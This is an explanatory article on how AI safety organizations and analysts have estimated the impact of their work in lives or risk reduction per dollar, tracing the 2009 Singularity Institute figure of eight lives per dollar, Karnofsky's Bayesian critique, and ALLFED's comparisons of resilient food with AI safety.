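# The track record of quantitative impact claims made by AI safety organizations

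## What an impact estimate claims and how it is built

AI safety organizations are research groups, training programmes and advocacy bodies that work to lower the risk of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. Since 2009, some of them, along with their funders and some analysts and private donors, have published impact estimates, which are numbers for the good this work does. Examples are lives saved per dollar, dollars per unit of risk removed and years of research gained. An estimate may describe what past spending achieved or what further spending is expected to achieve. Most estimates concern existential risk, meaning the probability of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future, and some do not separate AI risk from other existential risks.

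The money that such estimates could steer has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving, a large AI safety funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building (recruiting and training people for the field). According to its post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, these commitments are on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million in August alone. Emily Oehlsen, Coefficient Giving's president, who wrote the post, treats the dollars as only a proxy for finding good opportunities. More money may follow. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reported a projection of some $40 billion a year in new philanthropy, across all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI went public and the new donors spent a tenth of their assets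 annually. Anthropic has since gone public (Chen, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, 2026).

Alexander Berger, the funder's chief executive, told Smith why it took up AI about ten years ago: "It's a low probability, but a really big outcome". An impact estimate is an attempt to multiply the probability of an outcome by its size.

### The chain of factors

Evaluators can compare villages with and without bed nets to estimate a malaria charity's impact, but they can't compare worlds with and without an AI safety institute, so they multiply guesses instead. They usually multiply the probability of a catastrophe by the share of that probability the whole field's work could remove, the share of the field's effect that belongs to the project, and the number of people whose lives are at stake. The product is the expected number of lives saved, and dividing the project's cost by it gives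 the cost per expected life. "Expected" here means an average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. A one-in-a-million chance of saving 8 billion people therefore counts as 8,000 lives, even though the project saves nobody in nearly every possible future.

Take an invented research institute that spends $10 million. Its director believes that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone this century, that the field could remove a twentieth of that chance, and that the institute supplies a thousandth of the field's effect. Then 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.001 is five in a million. Across 8 billion people that makes 40,000 expected lives, at $250 each. Now change two of the inputs tenfold and leave the rest alone:

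| | Director's guess | Two inputs ten times lower | Two inputs ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Share the field can remove | 5% | 0.5% | 50% |
| Institute's share of that | 0.1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Expected lives saved | 40,000 | 400 | 4,000,000 |
| Cost per expected life | $250 | $25,000 | $2.50 |

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) quotes a figure from the charity evaluator GiveWell of $5,000 per life saved with bed nets. The institute is twenty times as cost-effective as bed nets under the director's guess, but only one-fifth as cost-effective under the pessimistic column. No observation of the institute's work would show which column is right.

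Real estimates vary just as much. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, an April 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, ran the chain twice for today's 8.3 billion people. The cautious run assumed a 1% chance that twenty years of research would cut the risk by 1%, and came out at one life saved per year of a researcher's work. The best guess assumed a 50% chance of a 5% cut after five years, and came out at one life saved per five minutes of work. The assumed chance and size of the cut account for a factor of 250 in the roughly 25,000-fold gap between the results. The rest comes from the size of the field, the length of the work and the years of life at stake.

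An input can also be plainly wrong. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) used a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe, which it attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety. A member of the group pointed out that its 2022 estimate was 25%, about 33 times higher. Hazem added a correction in May 2026 but otherwise left the article unchanged, endorsing it only as an illustration of sceptical assumptions.

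The same chain appears in the peer-reviewed literature, though for engineered pandemics rather than AI. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) computed the cost per life-year as C/(N × L × R), where C is the money spent, N is the number of catastrophes expected in a century, L is the life-years lost in each, and R is the proportion of the risk that the spending removes. They set C at $250 billion, roughly the cost of improving health systems worldwide for a century, L at 10<sup>16</sup> and R at 1%. They estimated N in several ways. A survey of conference participants, whose median answer was a 2% chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100, gives 12.5 cents per life-year. A model based on accidents with modified pathogens gives as much as $1,600. They offered the results as order-of-magnitude comparisons, which seems right because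 the choice of N can change the answer nearly 13,000-fold.

Thorstad objects that N and L in this model are linked, because a future with more catastrophes holds fewer people, so multiplying their averages gives the wrong product. The AI chain has the same weakness. Suppose the director thinks the problem is equally likely to be hard (a 20% risk, of which the field can remove 1%) or easy (a 2% risk, of which it can remove 10%). The field removes 0.2 percentage points in either case, but multiplying the average risk (11%) by the average removable share (5.5%) gives about 0.6 points, three times the correct figure.

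### Units and conversions

A basis point is a reduction in existential risk of 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in 10,000. A microprobability is one chance in a million, so a hundred of them make a basis point. Some writers call it a "microdoom" when the event is existential catastrophe. With 8 billion people alive, a basis point corresponds to 800,000 expected lives and a microprobability to 8,000. Dividing a cost per basis point by 800,000 therefore gives the cost per present life. For example, $100 million per basis point is $125 per life, and $4 billion per basis point is $5,000 per life, the same as for the bed nets. The invented institute buys a twentieth of a basis point for $10 million, which is $200 million per basis point, or $250 per life, as before.

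The conversion works only for absolute reductions. "A 5% cut in risk" may mean a fall from 10% to 9.5%, which is 50 basis points, or from 10% to 5%, which is 500 basis points. The period matters too. Thorstad separates the risk in one century, r, from the cumulative risk over n centuries, 1 − (1 − r)<sup>n</sup>. At 20% per century, humanity has only about an 11% chance of lasting ten centuries, so a one-basis-point cut in this century's risk is a much smaller reduction than a one-basis-point cut in the risk for all time.

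It is easy to make mistakes when converting units in these estimates. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) took an illustrative project that cuts existential risk by 0.6% for $8 billion to $20 billion and converted this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. If the cut is absolute, it is 60 basis points, and each costs $133 million to $333 million, about 83 times the published figures.

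NunoSempere points out that estimates in dollars per basis point of existential risk reduction can measure different things. One may value the lives at stake by what people would pay for an extra year of life. Another may give the highest price at which risk reduction would still beat global health charities. A third may give the lowest price at which the best available project can reduce risk by a basis point. The essay gives the example of headphones that are worth at least $6,000 to their owner, who can buy an excellent pair for under $500 and would be foolish to pay more. A funder choosing among projects that reduce existential risk should likewise base its funding bar, the worst cost-effectiveness it would accept, on what risk reduction costs to buy. If it uses what risk reduction is worth instead, ordinary projects will look like bargains.

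Other estimates count a proxy outcome, an observable result that stands in for risk reduction, such as a trained researcher or a cited paper. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, has its own proxy unit, the quality-adjusted research year (QARY), which weights research labour by ability and relevance. There is no fixed rate for converting QARYs into basis points of risk reduction, so any conversion requires another guess.

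### Whose effect, and whose lives

The director credited the institute with a thousandth of the field's effect. The quickest way to reach such a figure is to divide the field's total effect by its staff or budget, which gives an average impact. A donor deciding where to send the next dollar needs the marginal impact, the effect of that dollar or of one more person. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* explained that the marginal figure should be lower because 500 people would probably have much more than half the chance of averting disaster that 1,000 people have. In an invented example, if 500 people remove 0.8 percentage points of risk and 1,000 people remove 1 point, the average across the thousand is 10 microprobabilities each, but the second 500 add only 4 each. At that marginal rate, the institute's $250 per life becomes $625.

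Gross impact is everything that happened with the project's help. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the project. If there is a 60% chance that another funder would have paid for the institute anyway, only 40% of the gross effect is the donor's, and the cost per life rises from $625 to about $1,560. That is six times the advertised cost, with no change in the director's view of AI.

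Even careful counterfactual claims can add up to more than the total impact. If a researcher needed both a stipend from one organization and a mentor from another to enter the field, each organization can truthfully claim one additional researcher, and together they report two. Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide the credit so that the shares sum to the total. NunoSempere considers them impossible to compute for existential risk, because that would require considering many alternative worlds, and suggests reducing an estimate in proportion to the number of people the result needed as a rough substitute.

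The choice of whose lives to count can matter more than all of this. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* counts only people now alive. With 7.6 billion people of average age 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, extinction tomorrow would take 32.5 years from each person, or 247 billion life-years in total. Millett and Snyder-Beattie included future generations. Their total of 10<sup>16</sup> life-years, at their rate of 50 years per life, amounts to 25,000 times the present population. Using that total in the invented example lowers the cost per life from $250 to one cent. They also tested how much their result depended on the distant future by applying a 5% annual discount rate, which raised their survey-based estimate from between 12.5 cents and $5 per life-year to between $1,300 and $52,000.

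An estimate that counts future lives depends on background risk, the existential risk that remains, now and in later centuries, after a project has had its effect. If humanity survives AI this century but goes extinct from something else in the next, there will be few descendants to count. An estimate that counts only present lives depends much less on background risk, which is one reason to prefer it when comparing organizations.

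### What anyone can check

Forecasters have a standard way to find out whether their probabilities are any good. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen; in the example from Open Philanthropy's *Glossary of Terms*, predictions made with 30% confidence should come true about 30% of the time. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Here are five invented forecasts about a training programme:

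| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme opens on time | 90% | 1 | 0.01 |
| It fills 30 places | 80% | 1 | 0.04 |
| Ten graduates find safety jobs within a year | 70% | 0 | 0.49 |
| A graduate's paper gets 50 citations | 60% | 1 | 0.16 |
| A second funder joins | 20% | 0 | 0.04 |

The gaps sum to 0.74, and dividing by five gives a Brier score of 0.148. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25. Someone who answered 60% every time would be perfectly calibrated on this set, since three of the five events happened, but would still score 0.24 because identical answers don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Five forecasts are far too few to judge anyone by.

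The director's claim about risk cannot be tested this way. It compares two probabilities of catastrophe, 10% without the institute and 9.9995% with it, but only one outcome will occur, under one of the two conditions. Either a safe century or a catastrophe would be consistent with both probabilities. Even if someone could rerun the century with and without the institute, detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect) would take about 56 billion reruns of each kind.

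Proxy outcomes are easier to check. A funder can find out within a year or so whether ten graduates found safety jobs, and it makes enough grants for a pattern to emerge. Coefficient Giving, still under its old name, had scored 743 predictions as true or false when it first reported on their accuracy. Proxies even allow some experiments. NunoSempere suggests comparing applicants who narrowly got into a fellowship with those who narrowly missed. But no score on a proxy can test how much additional researchers reduce risk, so anyone estimating lives saved per dollar has to guess that amount, however good the forecasting record is.

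In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for the track record of forecasts reaching ten or more years ahead. He found it hard to learn much from them, partly because forecasters had often stated them too vaguely to judge.

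## The Singularity Institute's claim of eight lives per dollar

The best-known early impact estimate for AI safety comes from a talk by Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The institute was a small nonprofit that studied how to make advanced AI safe, and it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Salamon's talk, "How much it matters to know what matters: A back of the envelope calculation", closed the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York. The institute had founded the Summit, an annual conference on future technology, with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* archive page lists a recording and a transcript.

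Much of the talk was about decisions in general. A New Atlantis correspondent at the conference described a long introduction in which Salamon complained that people act out roles instead of pursuing goals, for example by spending four years in medical school without first comparing salaries. She recommended writing down rough estimates of what is at stake in a decision, and used AI risk as the worked example.

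### From four probabilities to 800 lives

Salamon multiplied four probabilities, which a LessWrong post inspired by the talk, *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, sets out:

| Input | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity eventually builds AI, unless something else kills it first | 80% | 80% |
| AI without safeguards kills everyone | 80% | 64% |
| People manage to build safeguards | 40% | 25.6% |
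| Current work is what saves them | 30% | 7.7% |

She put the product at about 7%, which, multiplied by roughly 7 billion people, gives 490 million expected lives. She then divided the lives by the effort needed to save them to get something like 800 lives per half day of work, or per $100 of funding. A slide behind her showed the same figures. They work out to eight lives per dollar, or 12.5 cents per life.

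The correspondent wrote only that she "breezes through more calculations" at this point, but the size of the effort can be calculated from the result. At eight lives per dollar, saving 490 million lives would cost about $61 million. At 800 lives per half day, it would take about 1,200 years of full-time work. The two figures agree if a year of work costs $50,000, which is close to what the Institute paid. Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran it, gave his salary as $48,000.

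The 7% is the chance that AI would have killed everyone and that current work prevents it. The correspondent guessed that it was the chance of the world ending, but on Salamon's inputs the chance that AI kills everyone is 38% (80% × 80% × 60%). Most of the argument therefore depends on the last two inputs, 40% and 30%, which concern how well safety work will go, and in 2009 there was almost no such work to judge by.

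Dividing eight lives by 7 billion people implies that each dollar reduces extinction risk by about one in a billion. Reducing the risk by one basis point would then cost about $87,500, compared with $200 million for the hypothetical institute in the previous section. The figure is also an average, not a marginal one.

### Whose dollars

In September 2013 the blogger Alexander Kruel, a frequent critic of the Institute, attributed to Salamon the claim of "8 lives saved per dollar donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute". Those were not her words, and a defender of MIRI accused him of misrepresenting her. The defender argued that Salamon had estimated the value of a good outcome from AI and that MIRI was studying only one route to it, so a dollar given to MIRI was not equivalent to a dollar given to the whole effort. Others replied that she had said "per $100 of funding", had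 shown a matching slide, and had not made the comment in passing.

Salamon more likely had a whole field's effort in mind than the Institute's alone, which supports the defender's case. The Institute's annual budget at the time of its 2011 fundraiser was around half a million dollars, so $61 million would have paid for more than a century of its work. If she had credited the entire 7% to ten years of the Institute's spending, she would have got nearly 100 lives per dollar.

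But the audience had good reason to hear it as a claim about the Institute. The speaker was an Institute researcher at a conference the Institute had co-founded, and according to The New Atlantis she concluded that people should fund AI research and the Singularity Institute. The LessWrong post presented the 7% as the chance that the Institute's current work would save the world. To apply the field's average to the Institute, a donor also had to assume that the Institute was as effective as the rest of the field and that its next dollar would do as much good as its average dollar.

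### Caveats, and how robust the bargain was

Salamon warned her audience not to "trust this calculation too much", because it contained many simplifications and guessed figures, and said anyone who found the stakes high should recalculate more carefully. But she also said that she had discussed the estimate with many people and that "the bargain seems robust". If AI developed gradually (a "soft takeoff"), she thought the number of lives saved per dollar might fall by a factor of ten, which would still put the cost of saving a life at $1.25.

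She was partly right. Halving all four probabilities reduces the result sixteenfold, to half a life per dollar, or $2 per life. That is still 2,500 times better than the $5,000 per life quoted earlier for bed nets. Making the two equal would require lowering the estimate 40,000-fold, for instance by cutting the 30% chance that current work makes the difference to less than one in 100,000. Ordinary disagreement about each input won't lower it that far, but a belief that the work is aimed at the wrong problem or does harm could.

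*Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity* gave a 20% chance to a "clean" world, in which intelligence is a single quantity that theory can capture. It applied Salamon's 7% only to that world, which left 1.4%. It gave a 60% chance to a "messy" world, in which AI develops more slowly and by experiment. Multiplying the probabilities for that world gave about 3%, or 1.8% after weighting. The paper also raised the concern that work on clean designs and work on messy ones would interfere with each other. The Institute favoured clean designs, and if it discouraged research on messy ones, funding it might lead to more deaths in the messy world. Salamon's calculation could not represent this harm, because a product of probabilities can never be negative.

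Commenters on the post were harsher. One called a statement like "Probability that AI will kill us = 80%" devoid of content. Another had already built a calculator with Salamon's numbers as the default values, and found that it gave huge returns for almost any kind of existential risk research. That should have worried the calculator's users, because a method that gives high estimates for nearly everything in a category does little to help people choose between organizations.

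Foresight Institute's *Yet More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit* praised the talk and agreed that society should put much more effort into AI, but objected that Salamon had left out the value of future AIs' own lives. It also argued that if humans decide as badly as the Singularity Institute's speakers said, that was one of the best arguments for developing AI as fast as possible, a conclusion Salamon is unlikely to have intended.

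### One chance in 2,000

Several large donors promised to match gifts to the Institute's summer 2011 fundraiser, up to $125,000. People discussing the appeal on LessWrong brought up the 2009 figure. One prospective donor called eight lives per dollar "an awful, awful lot" but was ready to give if it was true. Someone else replied that a back-of-the-envelope calculation with such a result was probably wrong.

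A commenter who had not watched the talk defended the figure by restating it as only a one-in-a-billion chance of averting extinction per dollar. At that rate, doubling the Institute's budget for a year would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of averting extinction, ignoring the matching funds and diminishing returns. The commenter did not find this obviously crazy, but would not assume odds that high for an organization merely because it said it was reducing extinction risk. Another commenter doubted that any credible method could produce an estimate even ten times lower.

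The one-in-2,000 figure is the same claim as eight lives per dollar, though it sounds more modest when the sums are small. At the 2009 rate, the $519 million that Open Philanthropy committed to AI safety for 2024 and 2025 would have removed 59 percentage points of extinction risk. Diminishing returns could explain part of the gap, but that explanation requires specifying how steeply returns fall, which the 2009 estimate did not do.

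In another LessWrong exchange about the figure, two participants disagreed over how to judge an unusual claim before looking at the argument for it. One argued that any reasonable person should start out thinking eight lives per dollar very improbable, and that believing sketchy arguments for extreme conclusions is generally bad policy. This sceptic guessed that even unlimited funding would cut total existential risk by only about 1%. The other replied that small efforts sometimes do have outsized effects, that nobody should be 97% confident of having so little control over the future, and that there is no guarantee of a warning that meets anyone's standards of rigour.

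### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, expressed the sceptical view mathematically in an August 2011 blog post, *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)*. He was answering GiveWell's followers, who had been asking about the Institute for some time. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) mentions several such requests and states that the writer knew the subject only from two blogs and from talking to the Institute's president, Michael Vassar.

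An unbiased estimate is one that is right on average, with errors as often too high as too low. Karnofsky argued that a donor should still not take it at face value, because the donor knows something beforehand about how much good charities usually do. Bayesian statistics calls this prior knowledge a prior. Let the prior be a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, and let the new estimate be e, with an error whose standard deviation is d. The best combined guess is then

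(m/s² + e/d²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/d²).

The combined guess is an average of the prior mean, m, and the estimate, e, with more weight on the more precise of the two. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the estimate is 10. If the estimate's error is 1, the combined guess is 5. If the error is 10, as large as the estimate, the guess is about 0.1. An estimate of 100 with an error of 100 yields about 0.01. So when the error grows in proportion to the claim, a larger claim should change the donor's guess less.

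The formula can be applied to Salamon's figure of eight lives per dollar if that figure is treated as an estimate with an error of eight. Suppose also that a typical good charity saves a life for $5,000, or 0.0002 lives per dollar, and that charities vary around this with a standard deviation of 0.0002. The formula then lowers the cost per life from $5,000 by about 12 cents.

That looks decisive, but the bell curve has done nearly all the work. On this prior, eight lives per dollar lies 40,000 standard deviations above the mean, and no realistic evidence could ever establish it. Suppose instead that charities differ by multiples, so that one ten times better than typical is no stranger than one ten times worse. The same formula then applies to the logarithms of the figures. With a prior centred on $5,000 per life and a standard deviation of one factor of ten, the results are very different:

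| Typical error in Salamon's estimate | Cost per life after adjustment (median) |
|---|---|
| A factor of 10 | $25 |
| A factor of 100 | $600 |
| A factor of 1,000 | $1,730 |

Here the adjustment removes most of the claimed advantage, but the Institute still beats the typical charity. Karnofsky was right that the figure needed a large correction. The size of the correction depends on the shape of the prior, and there was no record of similar projects from which to estimate that shape.

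*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a long LessWrong reply to this post and another Karnofsky wrote that year, argued that the case for existential risk charities holds even after the adjustment. One reader suspected that GiveWell had instead avoided recommending MIRI because doing so would have hurt GiveWell's own chances of growing.

Other defenders of existential risk work thought the argument understated the stakes. One called 7 billion "a stupidly low number", arguing that the value of future galaxies far exceeds that of everyone now alive, and suspected that whoever chose it had unconsciously wanted a figure that looked reasonable in human terms. In Karnofsky and Yudkowsky (2014), an email exchange with the Institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Karnofsky recalls how such conversations went around 2009. In his imagined dialogue, someone from LessWrong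 rejects GiveWell's recommendations because future people have value. Karnofsky replies that he values them too, and the other person asks why he isn't recommending existential risk charities. In a January 2014 conversation that Open Philanthropy (2014) posted, he told Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser that he was interested in global catastrophic risks and saw little importance in distinguishing them sharply from existential risks.

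### The 2012 assessment

In May 2012, Karnofsky criticized the organization itself in a long LessWrong post called *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, which recommended against donating to it. Part of his case was that he thought the Institute had neglected the difference between an "agent", which acts on the world to reach a goal, and a "tool", which works out an answer and shows it to a person, as Google Maps does with a route. If developers could build powerful tools, much of the danger the Institute was preparing for might never arise. He also thought the Institute's scenario was unlikely because it required many specific assumptions to all be true.

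The rest concerned the Institute's competence. He saw few impressive achievements or endorsements, and thought its activities fit its stated purpose poorly. According to notes on its plans from the previous year, hosted by Open Philanthropy (2011), Yudkowsky was turning his online essays into two books on rationality, while Salamon and her colleague Carl Shulman were trying to publish the group's ideas in academic venues, partly to raise its prestige. These projects may have been sensible, but they were only distantly related to the work on safeguards that Salamon's chain describes, even if a donor funded them hoping to save eight lives per dollar.

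Muehlhauser, by then the Institute's executive director, considered some of Karnofsky's objections correct, especially those about the organization's past competence. He thought the others, including the argument about tools, were incorrect but conceded that the Institute had not yet answered them in clear writing. He also said that the Institute was making comprehensive changes. In a separate reply about tools, Yudkowsky argued that a system that can plan well enough to be useful does not become safe just because a human reads the plan before carrying it out.

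Karnofsky and the Institute argued about whether the organization was good at its job. A donor can at least partly assess this, and the chain of probabilities behind Salamon's figure had left it out. Karnofsky did not propose a lower figure to replace hers, and the Institute did not defend it.

### The revision

People kept repeating the figure, often from memory. In one LessWrong discussion, a reader was sure they had heard such a claim but could not find it. Another could not find it either, but recalled that Salamon had calculated eight lives per dollar, "no doubt impressively caveated".

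Muehlhauser corrected the remark about the robust bargain in 2013, during the argument that followed Kruel's post. After pointing to the warnings that Kruel had left out, he said, "I don't think the estimate is anywhere near that robust." Salamon, who by then ran the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organization she had co-founded, agreed. She said the issue seemed more complicated than it had in 2009. Her estimate of what a donation could do about AI risk was lower, "though still high", and she would no longer call any particular calculation robust.

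She did not say how much lower. A reader asked for even a rough range, such as "between $1 and $50 per life saved", which would have been an 8-fold to 400-fold reduction from eight lives per dollar. Without a number, readers could not tell whether four years of criticism had changed her estimate a little or a lot.

Another participant asked whether eight lives per dollar was MIRI's official position, since as far as they knew no one had retracted it. The reply was that MIRI had no official positions on such questions, only individuals with opinions at a given time. That arrangement is normal for a research institute, but it is awkward for an impact estimate that donors use, because the organization benefits from the number while only the person who gave the talk is responsible for correcting it. Salamon corrected it candidly when challenged, but in a comment thread that few of the people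 who had heard the original figure would read.

### An outside model in 2017

The Oxford Prioritisation Project, a group of volunteers with £10,000 to give away, modelled MIRI again in 2017. Salamon had used a single number for each input. The project used Guesstimate, a spreadsheet tool that takes a range for each input, draws thousands of random combinations and returns a range of results. It built similar models of three other candidates: StrongMinds, which treats depression in Africa; the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat; and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice.

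A range shows how unsure the modellers are about each input, but not whether they chose the right inputs, so the problem of the clean and messy worlds remains. The project did follow Karnofsky's main recommendation by combining its raw results with a prior before comparing the four organizations. The project's *Expected value estimates we (cautiously) took literally* describes this step. The £10,000 went to 80,000 Hours.

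## ALLFED's estimates for resilient food and AI safety

David Denkenberger later used the Oxford Prioritisation Project's model of MIRI to represent AI safety in a comparison with feeding people after a nuclear war. He co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit that studies how to keep people fed when ordinary farming fails. Smoke from a full-scale nuclear war could block the sun for five to ten years, and the world stores only about half a year of food. ALLFED works on "resilient foods" that depend less on sunlight, such as seaweed, mushrooms, sugar made from plant fibre, and protein from bacteria that eat natural gas.

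*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) estimates an 84% to 99% probability that work on resilient foods is more cost-effective than work on AI safety. Three of the four authors had ties to ALLFED, which gave them an incentive to rank its work above a rival cause. But they published their inputs, went through peer review and answered critics in public, and several outsiders have estimated the value of similar work. ALLFED is therefore an unusually good case for testing how far an organization's assessment of itself can be trusted.

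### The food model

Like the Oxford project, the authors gave each input a range and drew random combinations of values, 32,000 in all. They did this for two sets of inputs. The "survey model" combined Denkenberger's inputs with answers from researchers who study global catastrophes. The other set came from Anders Sandberg, a co-author at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. These are the average values for full-scale nuclear war, with the product of the averages in the last row:

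| Input | Survey model | Sandberg's model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of war per year | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Years the preparations stay useful | 20 | 75 |
| Share of humanity's future potential lost in a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss the programme prevents | 30% | 20% |
| Cost of the programme | $80 million | $40 million |
| Share of humanity's potential saved | 1.5% | 0.5% |

Smaller shocks, which cut world food production by about 10%, add even more to the survey model's estimate: 2.3 percentage points. The model assumes that such a shock has a 3% chance of happening each year and would reduce humanity's potential by 13%. By this estimate, an $80 million programme would save nearly 4% of humanity's potential in total. Sandberg put the loss from a smaller shock at 0.03%, so these shocks add almost nothing to his total.

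The probability of nuclear war has some evidence behind it. ALLFED started from an older analysis of accidental launches, which implies about 2% per year, and lowered this to just under 0.8% because no such war had happened in the 47 years since 1975. The estimate leaves out deliberate attacks and wars involving China, so it may well be too low.

The 42% and 30% figures have much less support. ALLFED sent its survey to 32 researchers and got eight replies, four of them from people affiliated with ALLFED, two of whom co-wrote the paper. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that ALLFED's members would probably overestimate both the harm of nuclear war and the benefit of resilient food.

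### The AI safety model

For AI safety, the authors adapted the Oxford project's model and an earlier one by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey. The weighted average of their two estimates of the risk from AI was about 5%. They then assumed that doubling all the safety work that would otherwise happen would prevent 3% of the bad outcomes, or 0.006% for each researcher in an eventual field of 500.

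The next researcher should achieve more than this average because returns diminish. The authors assumed logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of effort adds the same benefit, so the next researcher achieves 1/ln 2, or about 1.4 times, the average across the doubling. They also assumed that each person who joins now eventually leads to 2.3 researchers, including that person. Multiplying the average by these two factors and the 5% risk gives about ten microprobabilities per recruit. At $6 million for a whole career, each microprobability costs about $600,000.

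That figure is a product of averages, which a few very favourable draws can pull up. The simulation's 90% range is 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup> to 1 × 10<sup>−11</sup> of humanity's potential per dollar, or $50 million down to $100,000 per microprobability. The geometric midpoint is about $2.2 million, which should be close to the median for a distribution of this shape.

In 2026, Denkenberger described the median "in the papers" as $2.5 million per microprobability for the three-billionth dollar spent on AI safety. Allowing for rounding, that matches the 2022 paper but not its companion, *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021), whose range has a midpoint of about $5 million. Both papers still give the same range for the cost of saving a present life through AI safety, $16 to $12,000.

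The $3 billion is roughly the cost of the field the model assumes, which is 500 careers at $6 million each. The paper treats the figure as conservative because donors had already pledged over $1 billion, even though it puts actual spending at only about $10 million a year.

### What 84% to 99% confidence means

The authors compared the three-billionth dollar for AI safety with three different dollars for food. The table gives the share of draws in which food won and, in brackets, how many times more cost-effective it was on average:

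| Money for resilient food | Survey model | Sandberg's model |
|---|---|---|
| The 100-millionth dollar | 84% (6 times) | 93% (4 times) |
| The average dollar of the programme | 92% (20 times) | 97% (10 times) |
| The next dollar | 98% (400 times) | 99% (100 times) |

Most of the difference between the first and last rows comes from assuming logarithmic returns, which means that a dollar's value is inversely proportional to the money already spent. ALLFED and its volunteers had put in less than $1 million worth of effort, so the next dollar is worth around 100 times as much as the 100-millionth. If early money mostly funds research that pays off only once the whole programme is complete, the 98% and 99% figures are no longer supported, although the 84% and 93% figures might still hold.

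An intervention can also win most draws and still be less cost-effective on average. The 2021 paper covers disasters that knock out electricity and industry, such as extreme solar storms and cyberattacks, and proposes preparations like backup shortwave radio and instructions for making hand tools. In Sandberg's version, the average dollar spent on these preparations beat AI safety in 76% of draws, yet AI safety was five times as cost-effective on average because it won some draws by very large margins. For the last dollar of the programme, the draws split evenly, and AI safety was 20 times as cost-effective on average.

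A donor who wants to save the most lives in expectation should use the average. Denkenberger and colleagues preferred the share of wins because the averages are very sensitive to the width of the ranges. That is a reasonable worry, but a 76% chance of winning is still not a reason to fund the option with the lower expected value. In a forum post about the 2021 paper, they also wrote that "AGI safety is more important and more total money should be spent on it," where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do every task a human can. Their argument was about where additional money would do the most good.

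To test how robust the 2022 result was, the authors set food inputs to the pessimistic ends of their ranges until AI safety came out ahead. This took changing three inputs in the survey model and five in Sandberg's. They did not vary the inputs to the AI safety model. The least certain of these, the share of bad outcomes that doubling safety work would prevent, ranges from 0.1% to 10%.

### Reviewers question the inputs

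Sempere, who wrote the 2026 essay on funding thresholds as NunoSempere, had examined an earlier version of the model in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021). That version, from *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes*, gave about 95% confidence that the next dollar would do more good if spent on resilient food than on AI safety. With his own inputs, Sempere got about 50%. He disagreed strongly with ALLFED about how likely cost overruns were and how much its work would help if governments used it, and he called the 95% "uncalibrated/untrustworthy". For the 100-millionth dollar, the model gave 60% and his inputs gave 15%, though he thought 15% was too low.

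Sempere still found the case for an organization in this area relatively solid. An even chance of beating AI safety is a good result if AI safety is a good use of money. He was less sure about ALLFED's competence, since some colleagues had a poor impression of its work and his questions about its budget and staff had gone unanswered. According to Denkenberger, Sempere has since said he respects ALLFED more.

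The Unjournal, which commissions expert reviews of research, published three evaluations of the 2022 paper, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*, by Bates, Hanea and Janzwood. Taylor (2023) summarized them in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*. The overall scores were 40, 65 and 80 out of 100. The lowest came from Alex Bates, a specialist in cost-effectiveness analysis. He called the cost of about $86 million to prevent some 40% of the damage from a full-scale nuclear war "prima facie absurd." The model seemed to assume that once researchers had invented the foods, the supply chains needed to produce and deliver them would survive the war.

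Bates also objected to the logarithmic returns. He argued that if the money buys an invention, the whole benefit comes with the last dollar. The authors replied that early research is cheap and improves the chance of success, which is plausible for choosing which foods to study but less so for building production capacity. Bates also pointed out that the authors chose their pessimistic inputs from within their own ranges, so one misplaced range could be enough to undermine the result.

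The authors conceded that the cost was "likely low" and said they had since raised their estimate, but they did not give a new figure in their reply. They also said that Sandberg had not seen the survey model's inputs before choosing his own. This removes one source of bias, but he remained a co-author, and his model still reflects one person's opinion.

### Buhl's estimate

Marie Buhl modelled a series of pilot projects for producing resilient food in Rethink Priorities' *Speedrun*, which she wrote in 2022 for a research group looking for projects to launch. She spent about ten hours on it, then another five to ten revising it after comments from ALLFED's staff. She estimated a cost of about $260 million per basis point, with a rough 70% interval from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. The estimate met the group's typical funding bar of $500 million per basis point.

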